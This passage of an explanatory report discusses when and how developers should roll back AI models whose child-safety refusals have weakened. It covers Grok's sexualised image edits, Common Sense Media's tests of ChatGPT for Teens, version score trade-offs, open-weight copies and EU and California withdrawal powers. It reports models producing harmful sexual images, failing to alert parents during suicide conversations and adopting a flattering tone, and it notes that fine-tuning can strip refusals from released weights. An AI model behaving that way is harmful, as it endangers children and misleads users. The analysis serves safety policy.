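Five days passed between the two announcements. At only 1,000 images an hour, Grok could have made 120,000 images in that time, though the first restriction presumably lowered the rate. Neither step was a rollback, and it isn't clear that a rollback would have helped, since an earlier version might have made the same images. The obvious emergency measure was to suspend the editing of photographs of people for everyone, in every Grok product, on the first day. That would have inconvenienced people who were retouching holiday pictures, which seems minor given what else the tool was producing.

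A more recent dispute is about a whole product, ChatGPT for Teens. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, an American watchdog that reviews media and technology for families. Its researchers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the product in August. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, but conversations about suicide and self-harm, some as long as an hour, produced only a handful of alerts to parents. The researchers also concluded that some protections had become worse with the launch, and they urged OpenAI to keep minors off the product until it was safer.

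OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before its parental controls were fully active. If so, the missing alerts are poor evidence about the finished product. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by repeating the tests with the controls on and publishing the results. Rolling back the model would not fix the alerts, because they are part of the system around it.

### The parts of a child-safety rollback rule

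No major developer appears to have published a complete rule for withdrawing a model whose refusals have weakened. The middle column of this table is an invented example, and its times and limits are only suggestions.

| Part | Illustrative rule | What developers have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rate of harmful responses is twice that of users still on the old version, or the model fails a repeated offline test | OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini version after a rise in content flags, but gave no figure |
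| Authority | The head of child safety can order a rollback alone | OpenAI describes who makes decisions about severe risks, but not about refusals |
| Deadline | Tighten filters within 2 hours, decide within 12 and finish within 36 | The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours, but OpenAI has not committed to a limit |
| Target version | The latest version that passed every child-safety test, with its own prompt and settings | OpenAI returned GPT-4o users to the previous version |
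| Evidence and reporting | Record the versions, dates, scores and number of people affected, and publish a summary | OpenAI promised to explain known limitations when it announces updates |
| Test for return | The repaired model passes on new prompts, then goes to a few users first | Meta said only that teenagers would regain AI characters when the new version was ready |

A doubled rate of harmful responses is enough to act on, provided that someone reads a sample to check that the classifier hasn't malfunctioned. Developers should not wait for proof that a child has come to harm, because such proof may take months to appear or never reach them. The same deadline should apply after a credible outside report, like TechCrunch's.

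One person with the power to order a rollback may order some unnecessarily, but waiting for a committee is worse when refusals of harmful requests have fallen. Users lose some improvements for a few days after a mistaken rollback, while a committee that can't meet until Monday may leave a dangerous model in use all weekend. The company can require more people to approve restoring the model than rolling it back.

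If nobody has decided by the 12-hour deadline, the rollback should go ahead by default, because otherwise the easiest way to keep a popular model in use is to ask for more data. In April 2025, OpenAI monitored for two days before it acted. That was reasonable for an unfamiliar problem, but a company that has written down what triggers a rollback shouldn't need as long.

Before each release, developers should choose the version they would roll back to and confirm that it still runs. They should not default to the previous version, since it may have failed too. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a minimum score of 0.90 on sexual content involving minors would have meant going back two versions, to GPT-5.2 Instant.

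Preserving evidence of the failure is difficult because some of the outputs may be illegal to keep. The team can keep scores, counts and version numbers instead, and any apparent CSAM goes through the separate reporting process. The public notice should describe the type of failure without explaining how to reproduce it, and parents of affected teenagers may need more than a brief mention in the release notes.

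### When the older model is worse for teenagers

OpenAI's August 2026 scores show how hard it can be to choose which earlier version to restore. The table gives the change in scores, in percentage points, if OpenAI had moved users from GPT-5.6 Sol back to either of two earlier versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. A plus sign means the older version was safer.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Return to June version | Return to May version |
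|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.922 | +1.7 | +6.9 |
| Sexual content | 0.914 | +5.6 | +7.5 |
| Gore | 0.765 | +6.2 | +3.2 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.901 | +6.6 | −4.9 |
| Teens: age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.865 | −14.0 | −10.9 |
| Teens: eating disorders | 0.808 | −17.3 | −15.1 |
| Teens: sexual content | 0.971 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| Teens: self-harm | 0.987 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
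| Teens: gore | 0.872 | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Teens: emotional reliance | 0.921 | +1.6 | +2.3 |

A rule based only on sexual content involving minors would favour going back to the June version. Teenagers would then get worse answers about eating disorders and dangerous challenges, so a rollback meant to protect children could leave many of them less safe.

Which harm is greater depends on how often each comes up. Suppose that in one month the model receives 1,000 requests for sexual content involving minors and has 50,000 conversations with teenagers about eating disorders, all similar to those in OpenAI's tests. Returning to the June version would prevent 17 unsafe responses of the first kind and cause 8,650 of the second. On those two tests alone, the rollback would be better only if each response of the first kind were at least about 500 times as bad as one of the second. That may be true of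 a response that helps someone abuse a child, but it is much less plausible for a borderline passage of fiction.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Sol and the June version on sexual content involving minors or on any of the teen tests. The eating-disorder set must be small, since even a 17.3-point gain on it was not significant. If OpenAI used the McNemar test on single responses, as it did in its May card, the set had fewer than about 80 prompts. The June version did significantly better on sexual content, gore and simulated self-harm. The best argument for going back to it therefore concerned self-harm, and the 1.7-point difference on sexual content involving minors added little.

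The May version's 6.9-point advantage on sexual content involving minors is large enough to take seriously, but it did worse than Sol in simulated self-harm conversations.

OpenAI could have served different versions to different users. It already estimates which users are under 18, so it could have kept Sol for them and returned adults to an earlier model. Teenagers would have kept the apparent gains on eating disorders, and adults would have had a model that was less willing to write sexual content about minors. OpenAI could also have sent conversations about self-harm to the June version. Each extra route adds another combination to test and another way to misclassify someone, so routing is better as a temporary measure. The permanent fix would be to train a new model that matches the May version on sexual content about minors and Sol on eating disorders.

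GPT-6 models have since replaced these versions in ChatGPT, and the choice of which version to give free users has recently been simpler. Infobae reports that the 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna gave answers about 12% shorter than the 7 October version, but its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the hardest questions. The earlier version had a more flattering tone, but its health answers scored better on all four versions of the test. OpenAI released the update anyway. The update still had lower factual error rates than August's GPT-5.6 Luna, but that is an argument only against returning to the August model, not the 7 October version.

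### Copies that a developer can't call back

A rollback works because the developer runs the model on its own computers. But when a company publishes a model's weights, other people can download them and run the model themselves. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it designed for teams that want to use their own infrastructure. OpenAI can publish a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. For the same reason, offenders could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.5 long after newer image generators appeared.

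Anyone releasing weights should therefore set a higher standard for the test before release, because the developer no longer has full control afterward. The test should also include fine-tuned copies, since users can remove refusals with further training.

Business customers cause a milder version of the problem. Many build products on a fixed version of a model to keep its behaviour from changing unexpectedly. They avoid a bad update until they choose to adopt it, but they may then stay on it after ChatGPT users have been returned to the earlier version. When OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT, it usually keeps them available through the API, so a rollback rule should state whether it also covers the API. For a child-safety failure, the developer could immediately apply stricter filters to the faulty version, tell customers why, and withdraw that version a few days later. The delay would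 give customers time to switch, since an abrupt shutdown could break unrelated products, such as a tool that sorts invoices.

### Who can order a withdrawal?

The clearest legal power to have a deployed model withdrawn is in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5.6, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first discuss the matter with the provider. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

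Article 93 does not specify a refusal score that would justify a withdrawal. A modest drop in one category would probably not be enough, particularly if the provider had added a filter. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was causing serious harm across the EU and the provider had failed to assess or reduce the risk.

Separate rules apply to finished products. Article 79 lets national authorities order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's AI Office can use similar powers when the same company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under the Act, withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while recall takes it out of use. If a system began refusing far fewer harmful requests, withdrawal alone would leave existing customers with the faulty system.

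Neither article requires the company to restore an earlier version. An authority could order a model off the market, but the company would still choose the replacement, which might be no safer.

Outside the EU, governments responded to Grok with less precise measures. The Express Tribune's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026) reports that California's attorney general had opened an investigation and that several countries had taken action against the chatbot. Britain was considering a ban on X itself, according to TechSpot. Blocking an entire service is cruder than switching off one feature, but the threat may have worked, since X tightened its restrictions within days.

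California will have more specific rules for products that teenagers use when Adam's Law takes effect in July 2027. The law is named after a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. It covers crisis referrals, alerts to parents and age checks, the three areas in which Common Sense Media says ChatGPT failed its tests. These duties apply to the whole product, so a company could break them even if its model's refusals hadn't changed.

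Legal orders are also slow compared with how quickly a company can replace a chatbot's model, which took OpenAI about one day with GPT-4o. Under Article 79, the authority must first evaluate the system, and the company then has up to 15 working days from the order to comply.
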